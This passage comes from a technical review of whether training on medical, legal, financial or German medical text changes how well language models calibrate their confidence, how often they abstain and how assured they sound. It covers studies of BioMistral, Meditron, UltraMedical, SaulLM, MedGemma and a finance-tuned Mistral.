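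Labrak and colleagues also tested both models on the health, nutrition, psychology and science questions in TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out common misconceptions. One question asks whether a uterus can grow back after a complete hysterectomy. From the reported percentages, BioMistral appears to have answered 60 of 99 questions correctly and Mistral 52, or 67 and 53 when the models were told to answer truthfully and not share false information. Next-word training makes a model more likely to repeat the claims that appear most often in its training text, even when they're wrong, so adding research papers could plausibly make it less likely to repeat popular myths. But eight questions is a small difference, and BioMistral did worse than Mistral on psychology and science with the ordinary prompt.

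### Weak models with low calibration error

Meditron-7B had a much lower ECE than BioMistral in every language, between 7.2 and 10.5 points. It was also far less accurate, averaging 38.2% on the ten English sets against 50.3% for BioMistral. On college medicine, one of the MMLU subjects, it scored 30.4%, where guessing gives 25%.

A model can have both low accuracy and a low ECE, because ECE measures only how closely confidence matches accuracy. A model with no medical knowledge that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 will be right about a quarter of the time, so its ECE over a large number of questions will be close to zero. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of at least 0.10, but it would help a doctor much more.

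Two other medical models in the same tables, MedAlpaca and BioMedGPT-LM, had even lower ECE scores, between about 4 and 8 points in every language. Their English accuracy was about 45%. PMC-LLaMA was also weak, averaging 27.8% in English, barely better than guessing. But its ECE was 12 to 15 points, so it was often sure of wrong answers.

Labrak and colleagues suggest that these models differ from BioMistral because they descend from Meta's LLaMA models, while BioMistral descends from Mistral. That seems plausible, but it means the comparison can't show what medical text did to Meditron. Testing that would require comparing Meditron with its strictly matched counterpart, the Llama 2 base model, which is missing from the tables. Meditron is also a base model, while BioMistral began as an instruction-tuned one, so the tuning explanation would predict a lower ECE for Meditron even if medical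 text had no effect on confidence.

### True and false medical statements

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, compared Meditron-7B and another medical model, Me-LLaMA-13B, with general models on 3,000 short medical statements. They turned facts from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them, into statements for the model to judge true or false. For every true statement they made three false ones by replacing one term with another of the same type. One false statement was that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug.

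The medical models Meditron and Me-LLaMA judged 82% and 83% of the statements correctly, level with the average of OpenAI's GPT models in the study. The small general models did much worse, with averages of 71% for Ministral 8B, 70% for Microsoft's Phi-3 models, 68% for Llama 3 and 59% for Qwen2.5. Three statements in four are false, so a model that answered "false" every time would score 75%, more than any of the small general models. The medical models' advantage is clearer on the true statements, where Meditron accepted 74% and the Llama 3 models only 39%.

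The Meditron model that came close to guessing on some exam questions therefore looks knowledgeable on Li and colleagues' statements. Each statement requires a single fact, whereas exam questions often need several steps of reasoning. If medical text mainly teaches single facts, this test is better for measuring its effect on confidence.

They drew calibration curves, which plot accuracy against confidence in 20 groups, but did not calculate ECE. The general models' curves were far from the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-3.5-mini were overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others. The medical models followed the diagonal more closely. Meditron was still overconfident at confidence levels between about 0.4 and 0.8, and its accuracy at higher confidence was uneven. Me-LLaMA was overconfident below 0.5 and close to the diagonal above 0.5.

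It is unclear what "overconfident" means in this study. A model choosing between "true" and "false" should give its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.5, so confidence below 0.5 must refer to something else. The paper's formula defines each group's accuracy as its "observed positive rate", the share of its statements labelled positive. On that reading, the curves compare the probability a model gives to "true" with how often the statements are true. A model that gave "true" a probability of 0.3 when 15% of such statements were true would count as overconfident. But it would be underconfident in its actual answer, "false", because it gave that answer a probability of 0.7 when 85% of the statements were false.

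The large share of false statements adds to the problem. If a model knew nothing and gave every statement a 0.5 probability of being true, its curve would fall 25 points below the line of perfect calibration, because only a quarter of the statements were true. The general models' poor curves could therefore come partly from not knowing the answers and partly from not knowing how many statements were false.

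Li and colleagues did not test Llama 2, the general model from which the medical models Meditron and Me-LLaMA were built. The general models they did test differ from the medical ones in developer, age and size. The curves shown for Llama, Qwen and Phi come from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, while Me-LLaMA has 13 billion. Unlike Meditron, Phi-3.5-mini had been tuned as an assistant.

Accuracy alone could also account for much of the difference. If two models are both 85% sure on average, and one is right 82% of the time and the other 68%, the first will look much better calibrated. Its better calibration would still be a benefit of medical text if the text had caused the higher accuracy, as the scarcity version suggests. Li and colleagues also found that models did notably worse on rare medical conditions, as scarcity predicts for accuracy. But comparing unrelated models can't show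 where the accuracy came from.

### UltraMedical and medical jargon

By contrast, Keng and Sun found UltraMedical less accurate and more overconfident than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In both tasks, the model read a sentence from a patient's record, then either picked the definition of a term from five options or decided whether the term was medical jargon. In plots of accuracy against confidence, UltraMedical's accuracy was consistently lower than its confidence in the high-confidence groups, while Llama's accuracy stayed closer to its confidence.

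The general model was clearly more accurate than UltraMedical at identifying jargon, but the difference on definitions is uncertain. On definitions, the 95% margins of error overlap (73.8 to 78.2 for the general model, 71.8 to 76.3 for UltraMedical). When Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant from the prompt, the two models scored almost the same, at 74.7% and 74.4%. On identifying jargon, the general model scored at least four points higher under all five versions of the prompt.

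The two models also made opposite kinds of error. UltraMedical tended to label ordinary words as jargon. Of the 197 errors that only the general model made, 196 were real technical uses that it missed, such as "dressings" for the coverings on a wound. UltraMedical's errors were more confident, too. Keng and Sun measured the distance between the scores that each model gave to its two options, before the scores become probabilities. On these errors the distance averaged 1.64 for the general model and 3.04 for UltraMedical. For two options, the formula for turning the distance d into a probability is

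probability of the chosen option = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A distance of 1.64 corresponds to a probability of 0.84, and 3.04 corresponds to 0.95. In one case UltraMedical labelled the word "elevated" as jargon with a distance of 5.88, a probability of 0.997.

Keng and Sun then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model of this type consists of layers of small units. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks process it further. Each unit adds something to the score of every option, so the final score is a sum:

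score of an option = Σ w_j × s_j

Here s_j is the direct contribution of unit j and w_j is its weight, normally 1. The model has 1,056 such units. The researchers adjusted only the weights, choosing the values that gave the best answers on 1,200 practice examples.

Reweighting raised UltraMedical's accuracy on identifying jargon from 53.1% to 56.1%, closing about half of its gap with the general model. Accuracy on definitions barely changed (74.1% to 74.2%). The general model's accuracy on identifying jargon fell from 58.8% to 57.8%, so reweighting does not always reduce errors. In UltraMedical, it reduced the weights of one attention head and one feed-forward block almost to zero. Removing the attention head's contribution alone corrected the labels for "tablet" and "addiction".

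Both of those units were also among the best single units at choosing definitions, so UltraMedical's excess of "jargon" answers came partly from units that help with medical vocabulary. Keng and Sun ranked all the units in each model by how well each one answered alone. The two models' rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.72 on definitions and 0.59 on jargon (1 would mean identical order, with the top units counting most). They conclude that fine-tuning increased the influence of units that already favoured jargon, rather than moving medical knowledge to new places. They add that their method measures only each unit's direct contribution to the answer, so it would miss changes that pass through later layers.

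If Keng and Sun are right, UltraMedical became more confident without learning more about jargon. That fits poorly with the scarcity version, in which added text supplies missing facts and reduces guessing. It fits the register version better, because medical text could teach a model to treat surrounding words as technical. The tuning explanation fits equally well, since rewarding a certain kind of answer would also strengthen the units that produce it. Keng and Sun report accuracy after reweighting but not calibration, so it is unclear whether the overconfidence fell along with the errors.

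The labels in the jargon task weaken this evidence. All the terms came from a dataset called README, in which medical experts had marked words they expected to be difficult for readers with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary when a program judged its medical definition similar enough to an everyday sense in the online dictionary Wiktionary. This means the experts had marked as difficult many of the words that UltraMedical was counted wrong for calling jargon. Some of its errors may depend on how jargon is defined, which would make its high confidence on them less alarming. UltraMedical was also overconfident when choosing definitions, a task that doesn't have this problem, though the difference in accuracy there is within the margin of error.

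Keng and Sun describe UltraMedical as fine-tuned on medical text, which could mean that it learned from example questions and answers, went through preference tuning, or both. Under the tuning explanation, any of these could cause overconfidence. Because the medical data and the training procedure changed together, Keng and Sun claim only to have found a difference between two models. Showing that the medical data caused the difference would require a version tuned in the same way on non-medical examples.

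### Models that read medical images

Medical models that answer questions about images give mixed results. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four models 1,179 closed questions about X-rays and other medical images and had each model state its confidence. The table gives ECE and AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

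| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.3 | 49.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.7 | 56.4 |
| Molmo | General | 27.7 | 51.9 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.6 | 49.6 |

Du and colleagues suggest, based on LLaVA-Med's high ECE, that fine-tuning on data from one field may damage calibration. Their table doesn't support this as a general rule, because the other medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the lowest ECE of the four models tested. MedVLM-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, which is the kind of training that causes overconfidence according to the tuning explanation. The four models also have different developers or designs, and none was built from another. The study doesn't report accuracy alongside ECE, so a high ECE could also mean that a model was wrong more often than the others but equally confident.

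The AUROC figures are in some ways more worrying. The stated confidence of both medical models did not help a user tell which answers were wrong. MedVLM-R1 had the best ECE, but its AUROC was still at chance, so a low calibration error again masked confidence scores that were useless for identifying wrong answers.

Models can be overconfident about medical images without medical training. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on medical images. They asked each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as the model's confidence. All eight were overconfident, with gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.19 to 0.34. Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, was right 60.5% of the time, but its confidence was 94.3%. Larger models were more accurate in some families, but their gaps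 were no smaller.

Byun and colleagues also show that ECE can improve without any gain in knowledge. They fitted a simple curve that converts each confidence score into a new one, using questions with known answers. On closed questions this cut the average ECE of the models' stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038. The curve keeps the scores in the same order, so a confident wrong answer still ranks above a hesitant right one and AUROC doesn't change. Extra medical text could improve ECE in a similar way, by making a model less sure of everything.

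### Comparing the studies

The type of question seems to matter at least as much as the training text. BioMistral's scores varied between PubMedQA and the other sets, and UltraMedical's disadvantage was much larger on identifying jargon than on definitions. Sinha et al. (2024), in *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models*, reached a similar conclusion for models that classify biomedical texts. They found that a model can often be both domain-specific and uncertainty-aware, and that the task influences its output probabilities much more than either property does.

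BioMistral is the one medical model here that differs from its counterpart only in extra training on raw text, and it gives the only measured change in ECE that could bear directly on the pretraining explanation. ECE changed by about two points in the direction the scarcity version predicts, but this could also be because the added text undid some of the earlier tuning.

| Study | Medical model and comparison | Direction for the medical model | Size | Quality of the match |
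|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrak and colleagues | BioMistral against Mistral 7B Instruct | Better calibrated in six of seven languages, worse in Chinese | ECE about 2 points lower on average | Good, but the text came after instruction tuning and there was no control text |
| Labrak and colleagues | Meditron-7B against BioMistral | Better calibrated, much less accurate | ECE of 7.2 to 10.5 against 13.5 to 19.7 | None; different starting models, only one of them tuned |
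| Li and colleagues | Meditron-7B and Me-LLaMA-13B against small general models | Better calibrated | Curves only | Poor; neither starting model tested |
| Keng and Sun | UltraMedical against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | More overconfident on both tasks | Curves only; score distance on disputed jargon errors 3.04 against 1.64 | Partial; same size and design, different data and tuning |
| Du and colleagues | LLaVA-Med against LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo | Worse calibrated | ECE of 44.3 against 32.7 and 27.7 | Poor; unmatched models, stated confidence only |
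| Du and colleagues | MedVLM-R1 against LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo | Slightly better calibrated | ECE of 25.6 against 32.7 and 27.7 | Poor, for the same reasons |

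## Whether domain text changes how often models abstain and how assured they sound

Abstention and wording are the signs of confidence that chatbot users can see. Comparisons of domain-trained and general models on these signs seem to be even rarer than comparisons of their calibration. Of the four comparisons below, the legal and German ones cover models trained further on raw text. The medical and financial ones cover models adapted with example answers, so they are evidence about tuning.

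### Legal facts and permission to say "I don't know"

In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) turned facts about court cases and legislation from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, into 8,920 short questions, such as who wrote the majority opinion in *Lau v. Nichols*. More than a third are about which jurisdiction a case or law belongs to. The researchers tested SaulLM and seven general models on these questions, all instruction-tuned and with at most about 8 billion parameters.

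Each model answered with and without five worked examples, and with and without an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it couldn't answer. None of the examples contained that reply. An answer counted as right if it contained the correct name or a recognised variant. This rule matters for Mistral, which tends to answer in full sentences. With examples and permission to abstain, its precision was 63.0% under this rule, but 8.1% when answers had to match the official name exactly.

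In the table, precision is the share of answered questions that the model got right, and recall is the share of all questions that it got right. All figures are percentages.

| Model and prompt | Permission to abstain | Abstained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM, five examples | Yes | 39.8 | 81.2 | 48.9 |
| SaulLM, five examples | No | 0.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Mistral, five examples | Yes | 5.8 | 63.0 | 59.4 |
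| Mistral, five examples | No | 0.8 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| SaulLM, no examples | Yes | 85.6 | 68.3 | 9.9 |
| SaulLM, no examples | No | 0.1 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Mistral, no examples | Yes | 14.9 | 65.3 | 55.6 |
| Mistral, no examples | No | 1.4 | 58.5 | 57.7 |

With examples and permission to abstain, SaulLM's precision was 18 points higher than Mistral's, but only 3 points higher without that permission. Most of SaulLM's advantage therefore came from skipping questions rather than from knowing more law.

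The small difference in knowledge is not surprising, because every fact in the test comes from Wikidata or Wikipedia and general models had probably seen much of that material already. The scarcity version of the pretraining explanation predicts the largest effect on obscure cases, such as the randomly chosen federal cases that Dahl and colleagues used, but this test contains few obscure cases.

### Which questions SaulLM skipped

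The table also gives a rough idea of how SaulLM would have done on the questions it skipped. With five examples it got 62.9% of all questions right when it had no permission to abstain, and 48.9% when it did. If its other answers stayed the same, the lost 14.0 points were spread over the 39.8% of questions it skipped:

accuracy on skipped questions = (62.9 − 48.9) / 39.8 ≈ 35%

The model tended to skip questions it was less likely to answer correctly. It would have been right on about 35% of the questions it skipped, compared with 81% of those it answered.

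SaulLM's abstentions also left it with about 940 fewer correct answers than Mistral, but it gave about 1,000 wrong answers where Mistral gave about 3,100. A test that awards a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one would rank Mistral higher, which is the problem with test scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe. Deducting more than about 0.45 points for each wrong answer, a fairly mild penalty, would put SaulLM ahead.

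Without worked examples, SaulLM's abstentions were much less useful. It skipped 85.6% of the questions, and the same calculation suggests that it would have got about 60% of those right (roughly 4,500 questions), not far below its 68% accuracy on the few it answered.

Mistral skipped far fewer questions than SaulLM, but a larger share of them were questions it would have got wrong. After adjusting for the few it skipped even without permission to abstain, it would have been right on only about 2% of the questions it skipped when given examples, and about 16% without them. The two models could be equally good at recognising their weak answers and still show this pattern if Mistral abstains only when it is much less certain. A fair comparison would require their precision at the same abstention rate, which these figures don't provide.

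The calculation assumes that permission to abstain changes only which questions a model skips. That assumption fails for at least one of the other models. With five examples, Google's Gemma-7B got 29.9% of all questions right without permission and 45.8% with it, although it skipped many more. Skipping more questions can't raise that percentage, so the added instruction must have changed its answers too. If the instruction also improved the answers that SaulLM gave, SaulLM would have been right on more than 35% of the questions it skipped.

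### Why legal text may not explain the difference

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that additional pretraining on legal documents substantially improves precision. Their comparison can't show this, because SaulLM's developers and Mistral AI used different instruction data.

Instruction data can affect abstention directly. Suppose one example in fifty asks for information that isn't available, and the sample answer says so. Training on these examples makes a model more likely to reply this way to similar requests, while training on a set in which every question has a full answer makes it less likely. A modest difference between two sets could therefore produce a large difference in how often the models abstain, even if neither set contains anything about law.

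Raw legal text seems a less likely source of the habit of abstaining. Judgments, statutes and patent documents seldom contain a question followed by "I don't know". Court transcripts do, because witnesses say it often, and SaulLM's corpus included some transcripts. SaulLM may have learned abstention from witness testimony, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Abstention varied widely among the seven general models, even without special legal training. With five examples and permission to abstain, Llama 3 skipped 2.8% of the questions and Llama 2 skipped 83.2%, although Meta developed both. Microsoft's Phi-3 skipped 33.5%, close to SaulLM's rate. The 34-point difference between SaulLM and Mistral is much smaller than the 80-point difference between the two Llama models.

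Abstention also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding five worked examples cut SaulLM's rate from 85.6% to 39.8% but raised Llama 2's from 4.5% to 83.2%. El Hamdani and colleagues found that the examples taught the models what kind of answer to give. Without them, models often named a US state when the expected jurisdiction was the United States, and all of them reversed plaintiff and defendant. Some of the apparent uncertainty may therefore have been about what was being asked.

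As with the LegalBench-Instruct scores, the missing control is a copy of Mistral 7B with SaulLM's instruction tuning but no added legal text. Without that control, SaulLM's abstentions fit both explanations.

### Medical questions with no answer

Every question in the legal test has an answer, so a model's abstentions may just reflect gaps in its knowledge. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) avoids this problem because 5,964 of its 17,892 questions about hospital patients are unanswerable.

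Its developers used a language model to turn the anonymised hospital records of 100 patients into conversations between doctor and patient, one for each hospital stay. The model being tested reads all of a patient's conversations, about 75,000 tokens on average, and answers short questions. To make a question unanswerable, the developers slightly altered a reasonable clinical question so that the record no longer supported any answer. They checked about 300 questions by hand and found no faults.

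The most useful comparison is between MedGemma and Gemma 3. The table shows how often each model correctly abstained on the unanswerable questions and how often it was right on the answerable ones, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Abstained when no answer existed | Right when an answer existed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 9.8 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.0 | 33.9 |
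| MedGemma 27B | 64.6 | 25.1 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (general) | 92.3 | 56.1 |

MedGemma abstained more often than Gemma 3 at both sizes. The 4-billion-parameter version also answered more questions correctly, although it still invented an answer to about nine in ten unanswerable questions. The larger version was right less often when an answer existed, and it may have become more inclined to decline in general. This is hard to judge because the scoring counts a mistaken "not answerable" as a wrong answer, and the published results don't separate these mistakes from other wrong answers.

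At the larger size, almost all of MedGemma's advantage over Gemma 3 came from unanswerable questions about a single hospital stay, where MedGemma abstained 56.4% of the time and Gemma 3 33.3%. On unanswerable questions spanning several stays, the two models abstained at nearly the same rate, 72.9% and 72.7%.

This result has little bearing on the effect of raw text because, by Ren and colleagues' classification, MedGemma's medical training used example answers and reinforcement learning. MedGemma didn't abstain less than Gemma 3, so tuning doesn't always make models more willing to guess. As with the financial model FinTral, the effect of tuning seems to depend on which answers the training rewards. The result also has little bearing on the scarcity version. A model that invents a reason for a patient's change of antibiotics has failed to detect that the record contains none, and more medical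 knowledge wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

Medical adaptation did not generally make models abstain. Four other medical models abstained on between 0% and 2.2% of the unanswerable questions. Lingshu-32B never abstained, yet it answered the answerable questions correctly almost exactly as often as the larger MedGemma. The test includes no obvious general-purpose counterpart for any of these four, so it can't show whether medical training removed a tendency to abstain or their starting models lacked one.

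Adding an external memory increased correct abstention more than medical training did. *MedLoCoMo* also tested Gemma 3 27B with such a memory, a program that extracts notes from the conversations and supplies only those that seem relevant to the question. The model's rate of correct abstention rose from 53.0% to about 88%, with no change to its weights. The larger MedGemma outscored Gemma 3 on this measure by less than 12 points.

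### Invented figures in financial summaries

Summaries can also be used to test restraint, since a faithful summary of a passage with no monetary amounts shouldn't contain any. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) used this to test how financial training affects Mistral-7B-Instruct.

They made a financial version by training it on about 1,000 synthetic examples. Each example paired a request and a passage with a suitable answer, such as a summary or a list of key points or risks. A second version also trained on 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. Neither version received further pretraining on raw text, or preference tuning after the financial examples.

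All three models summarised 240 passages, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from US companies' annual regulatory filings. A program searched the summaries for invented amounts in a named currency. It flagged 82.5% of the summaries from the financial version and 5.4% of those from the original model. For the version with extra training in calculation, the figure is 90.8% in the paper's tables but 98% in its abstract.

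The program sometimes flagged amounts as invented when a model had copied them correctly from the passage. These errors account for nearly all the amounts it flagged in the original model's summaries of real company reports. The 120 passages with no monetary amounts avoid this problem, since any amount in the summary must be invented. The original model added an amount to 0.8% of these summaries, the financial version to 96.7%, and the version with extra calculation training to 90.0%.

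Many of the inventions were stock phrases. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the financial version's summaries and in none of the original's, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37%. One passage gave 142% growth in a company's data-centre revenue but no amount. The original model's summary repeated the 142%. The financial version's summary included revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and a fall in operating income, none of which was in the passage.

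Li and Liu call this template injection, meaning the model has learned what a financial summary usually contains and supplies it whether or not the source does. They haven't traced the templates to particular training examples. The account is plausible because the financial version got better at tasks with a fixed layout, with its automatic score for extracting key points rising from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5, while its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. The new summaries were fluent and looked professional, which makes the invented figures harder to spot.

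Adding training in calculation to the financial version did not stop it inventing amounts, although such training can improve calculation. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of 50 test problems right to within 1%, while the original model got none. To check whether the amount of training was responsible for the inventions, Li and Liu trained another copy on 3,500 summary examples. It invented amounts less often, in 64.6% of summaries, but on the synthetic passages they inspected it also repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventions. So the kind of example probably matters more than the number, though this control is too flawed to show by how much.

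The study partly supports the tuning explanation, because about 1,000 example answers, with no added raw text, removed most of a model's restraint. But the original model was already instruction-tuned and rarely invented amounts, which complicates that explanation. Li and Liu infer that instruction tuning had created this restraint and that the financial examples destroyed it. The first inference is a guess, because they didn't test the base model from which Mistral AI made the instruct version.

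The question-and-answer examples used to train the financial model may also have taught it an assured tone. Financial summaries normally state revenue, growth and cash flow as settled facts, and the model may have learned to do the same. This resembles the explanation that models pick up an assured tone from pretraining text, except that here the tone would come from the answers. Training a version on the same financial passages without the questions and answers would show whether the prose alone has this effect. It would also help to check what the answers contain, since examples that replied "the passage gives no revenue figure" might have preserved the model's restraint.

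### Whether professional tone arrives before knowledge

Of these comparisons, only the German work on medical text tracks how a model's style changes as it trains on more raw text. In the later of their two studies, Doll and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. They saved 18 checkpoints of each model during a single pass through the text. As in the earlier study, they merged each trained model with its starting version, here using the same settings for every checkpoint.

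At each checkpoint they measured accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions and had GPT-5-mini compare the model's answers to 216 open-ended prompts with those of the starting version. To find how quickly each measure improved, they fitted a curve that rises steeply and then flattens:

score after x tokens = starting score + total gain × (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here τ sets the speed of improvement. The score reaches 90% of its total gain at x = τ × ln 10, or about 2.3τ. The figures given earlier, 1.7 billion tokens for judged quality and 3.5 billion for exam accuracy, are the medians of this value across the models.

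These figures exaggerate the lag. On a curve that reaches 90% of its gain at 3.5 billion tokens, a model has made about two thirds of that gain by 1.7 billion. By then, it would have learned much of the medicine it was going to learn, but its judged quality would have nearly stopped improving.

The lag is also uncertain, since exam accuracy levelled off first in one of the six models with usable curves for both measures. The p-value of 0.06 means that a difference this large would appear about 6% of the time if the two measures improved at the same speed. Doll and colleagues treat the lag as a consistent tendency, which seems right.

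The finding that style levelled off before factuality is based on ratings by GPT-5-mini, which scored each answer from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. The difference was clearest in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, while all the ratings moved much less in the Qwen3 models. The evidence for the pattern therefore comes mainly from one family of models, and GPT-5-mini's factuality ratings are limited by its own medical knowledge.

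A simpler measure that doesn't use a judge gives some support. The researchers compared how often each token appeared in a checkpoint's answers and in the starting model's answers. Most of the change in vocabulary occurred within the first 2 billion tokens. Only five of the eight curves were usable, and these reached 90% of their total change after a median of 1.9 billion tokens, close to the figure for judged quality.

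Doll and colleagues warn that a model with only a little extra pretraining can sound authoritative before it has the facts to justify it. This would match the register version of the pretraining explanation, because the tone would come from raw text. But they measured style and preference, not confidence or whether the models declined to answer. An answer can be clear, helpful and engaging and still say that the diagnosis is uncertain. Their token counts show that the vocabulary changed, but not whether the new words were more assured.

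The only direct evidence on assurance in the German work comes from the earlier study, in which GPT-4.1 flagged far fewer of the 7-billion-parameter models' answers as overconfident after adaptation. Those answers came from fully trained models, so they don't rule out a brief period of unjustified assurance early in training.

Researchers could settle part of this with little extra work by using the saved checkpoints. The checkpoints within each run share a starting model and merging settings, and differ mainly in how much medical text they were trained on. Researchers could count hedging words such as "möglicherweise" ("possibly") in the answers at each checkpoint and compare wrong answers with right ones. If hedging on wrong answers fell during the first 2 billion tokens, the raw text would be the likely cause. They would still need a second run on general German text to show whether the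 medical content was responsible.

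## Separating the effect of domain text from the effect of later tuning

Most comparisons between domain-trained and general models are much less controlled than a comparison between the German checkpoints. The two models may differ in starting weights, tuning, prompt and accuracy, and any of these differences can affect measured confidence more than the domain text does.

### What a comparison must hold fixed

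Separating the effect of domain text from that of later tuning requires comparing models that started from the same model. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), which tests models on classifying sentences from medical abstracts, compares BioMistral with a newer release of Mistral 7B Instruct than the one BioMistral's developers started from. BioMistral therefore has extra medical training, while the other model is a newer chat model, and the researchers do not attribute any difference between the two to domain text or tuning alone.

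The domain model and the general model must also get the same later tuning, and the domain model must get it after the domain text. Keng and Sun's comparison of UltraMedical and the comparison of SaulLM on legal facts don't meet this condition because the general models were tuned on different data from the domain models. BioMistral doesn't meet it because its medical text came last.

A comparison of base and tuned models also has to use the same prompt format for both. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once in its chat format. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, ECE was 0.066 for the base model, 0.118 for the tuned model with the plain prompt, and 0.167 for the tuned model in chat format. About half of the apparent effect of tuning therefore came from the format. The share was at least as large for the bigger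 Llama model, but much smaller for the Qwen and Gemma models.

The test questions must be absent from both models' training data, because a model that has trained on a question can be right and very sure without knowing much else about the subject. Outsiders can rarely check this. *Trade-offs in Medical LLM Adaptation* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) reports a related check of whether five general and medical models had already trained on a collection of French medical text. Given the first 400 characters of each of 1,915 documents, no model reproduced the original continuation exactly. A looser test based partly on perplexity flagged between 82% and 96% of the documents as suspicious, which is too many to be credible, and the paper calls the test inconclusive. Questions written after a model's training data ends are safer.

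If an overconfident model becomes more accurate but no more confident, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy narrows. A study should therefore compare models of similar accuracy, or at least report confidence and accuracy separately. One way to match accuracy is to use half of the questions to find subjects on which the models are about equally accurate, then compare their gaps on the other half. This is better than looking only at questions that both models got wrong, because even a well-calibrated model has some confidence in its wrong answers.

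### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They give the overconfidence gap, in percentage points, for four versions of one model on the same medical questions.

| Version | Before tuning | After tuning | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | +2 | +12 | +10 |
| Domain | +3 | +14 | +11 |
| Effect of domain text | +1 | +2 | |

Domain text adds 1 point to the gap before tuning (3 − 2) and 2 points after it (14 − 12). Tuning adds 10 points to the general model (12 − 2) and 11 to the domain model (14 − 3). The interaction is the amount by which one effect changes in the presence of the other:

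interaction = (14 − 12) − (3 − 2) = 1

Suppose a researcher has only the domain chat model and the general base model. Their overconfidence differs by 14 − 2 = 12 points, of which 1 comes from the text alone, 10 from tuning alone and 1 from the interaction. If the researcher attributed all 12 points to medical text, its effect would look six to twelve times as large as it is, depending on whether the interaction is counted as part of that effect.

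Comparing the domain base model with the general chat model leads to the opposite mistake. The difference is 3 − 12 = −9, which wrongly suggests that medical text removed most of the overconfidence. The comparison of Meditron-7B with BioMistral has the same mismatch.

Small text effects are also hard to measure. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 60%, each gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be about 2.2 points for the effect of the text and 3.1 for the interaction. Giving all four versions the same questions reduces these standard errors, but a study of this size could easily measure the effect of tuning and still not show whether the text had any effect.

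### Overconfidence without special legal training

General chat models can be overconfident about a professional field without special training in it. Dahl and colleagues asked such models about federal cases and compared each model's confidence with how often its answers contained nothing invented. All four models were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2, 0.099 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2.

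Comparing these older models can't separate the two explanations, because the models differ in developer, size, pretraining text and tuning. They do show that a model can be overconfident about law without being a specialised legal model.

They also show why accuracy has to be held fixed. If the ECE figures cover the same answers as the rates of false answers, GPT-4 was right about 42% of the time with an average confidence of about 61%, and Llama 2 was right about 12% of the time with an average confidence of about 54%. Llama 2's calibration error was more than twice GPT-4's, although its average confidence was slightly lower.

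Calibration was worse on questions about lower courts, where the models also invented more answers. This fits the explanation that overconfidence comes from scarce pretraining text, since less text discusses district court decisions than Supreme Court decisions. But the same pattern would appear if tuning had made the models about equally confident on every question, whatever they knew. Other errors seem more likely to come from the pretraining text. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models named a few judges far too often, and Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, a prominent nineteenth-century justice.

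### Fine-tuning on facts a model already knows

Later training can raise overconfidence even if neither human raters nor test scores reward it. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B try each question in OpenBookQA, a science test, several times. They used its answers to label each fact as known or unknown to the model. They then made six training sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known facts, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each.

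Calibration got worse as the share of known facts rose, on OpenBookQA's test questions and on two other sets. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. When the model trained on known facts, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. When it trained on unknown facts, accuracy and confidence rose together. On questions from outside the training set, the model trained on known facts averaged above 85% confidence in both its right and its wrong answers.

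Log loss can produce this result. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, raising it to 0.99 cuts the loss on that question from 0.105 to 0.010, although the answer was already right. Excess confidence would increase the loss on new questions whenever the answer was wrong, but it does not increase the loss on a training question that the model has mastered.

Deleting a quarter of the known facts improved calibration on one test and worsened it on another. Keeping them but discouraging high confidence on those questions alone worked better. With one version of this method, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 11.2 points to 2.5, and accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 84.8% without it. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues discouraged confidence on every question or on a random selection.

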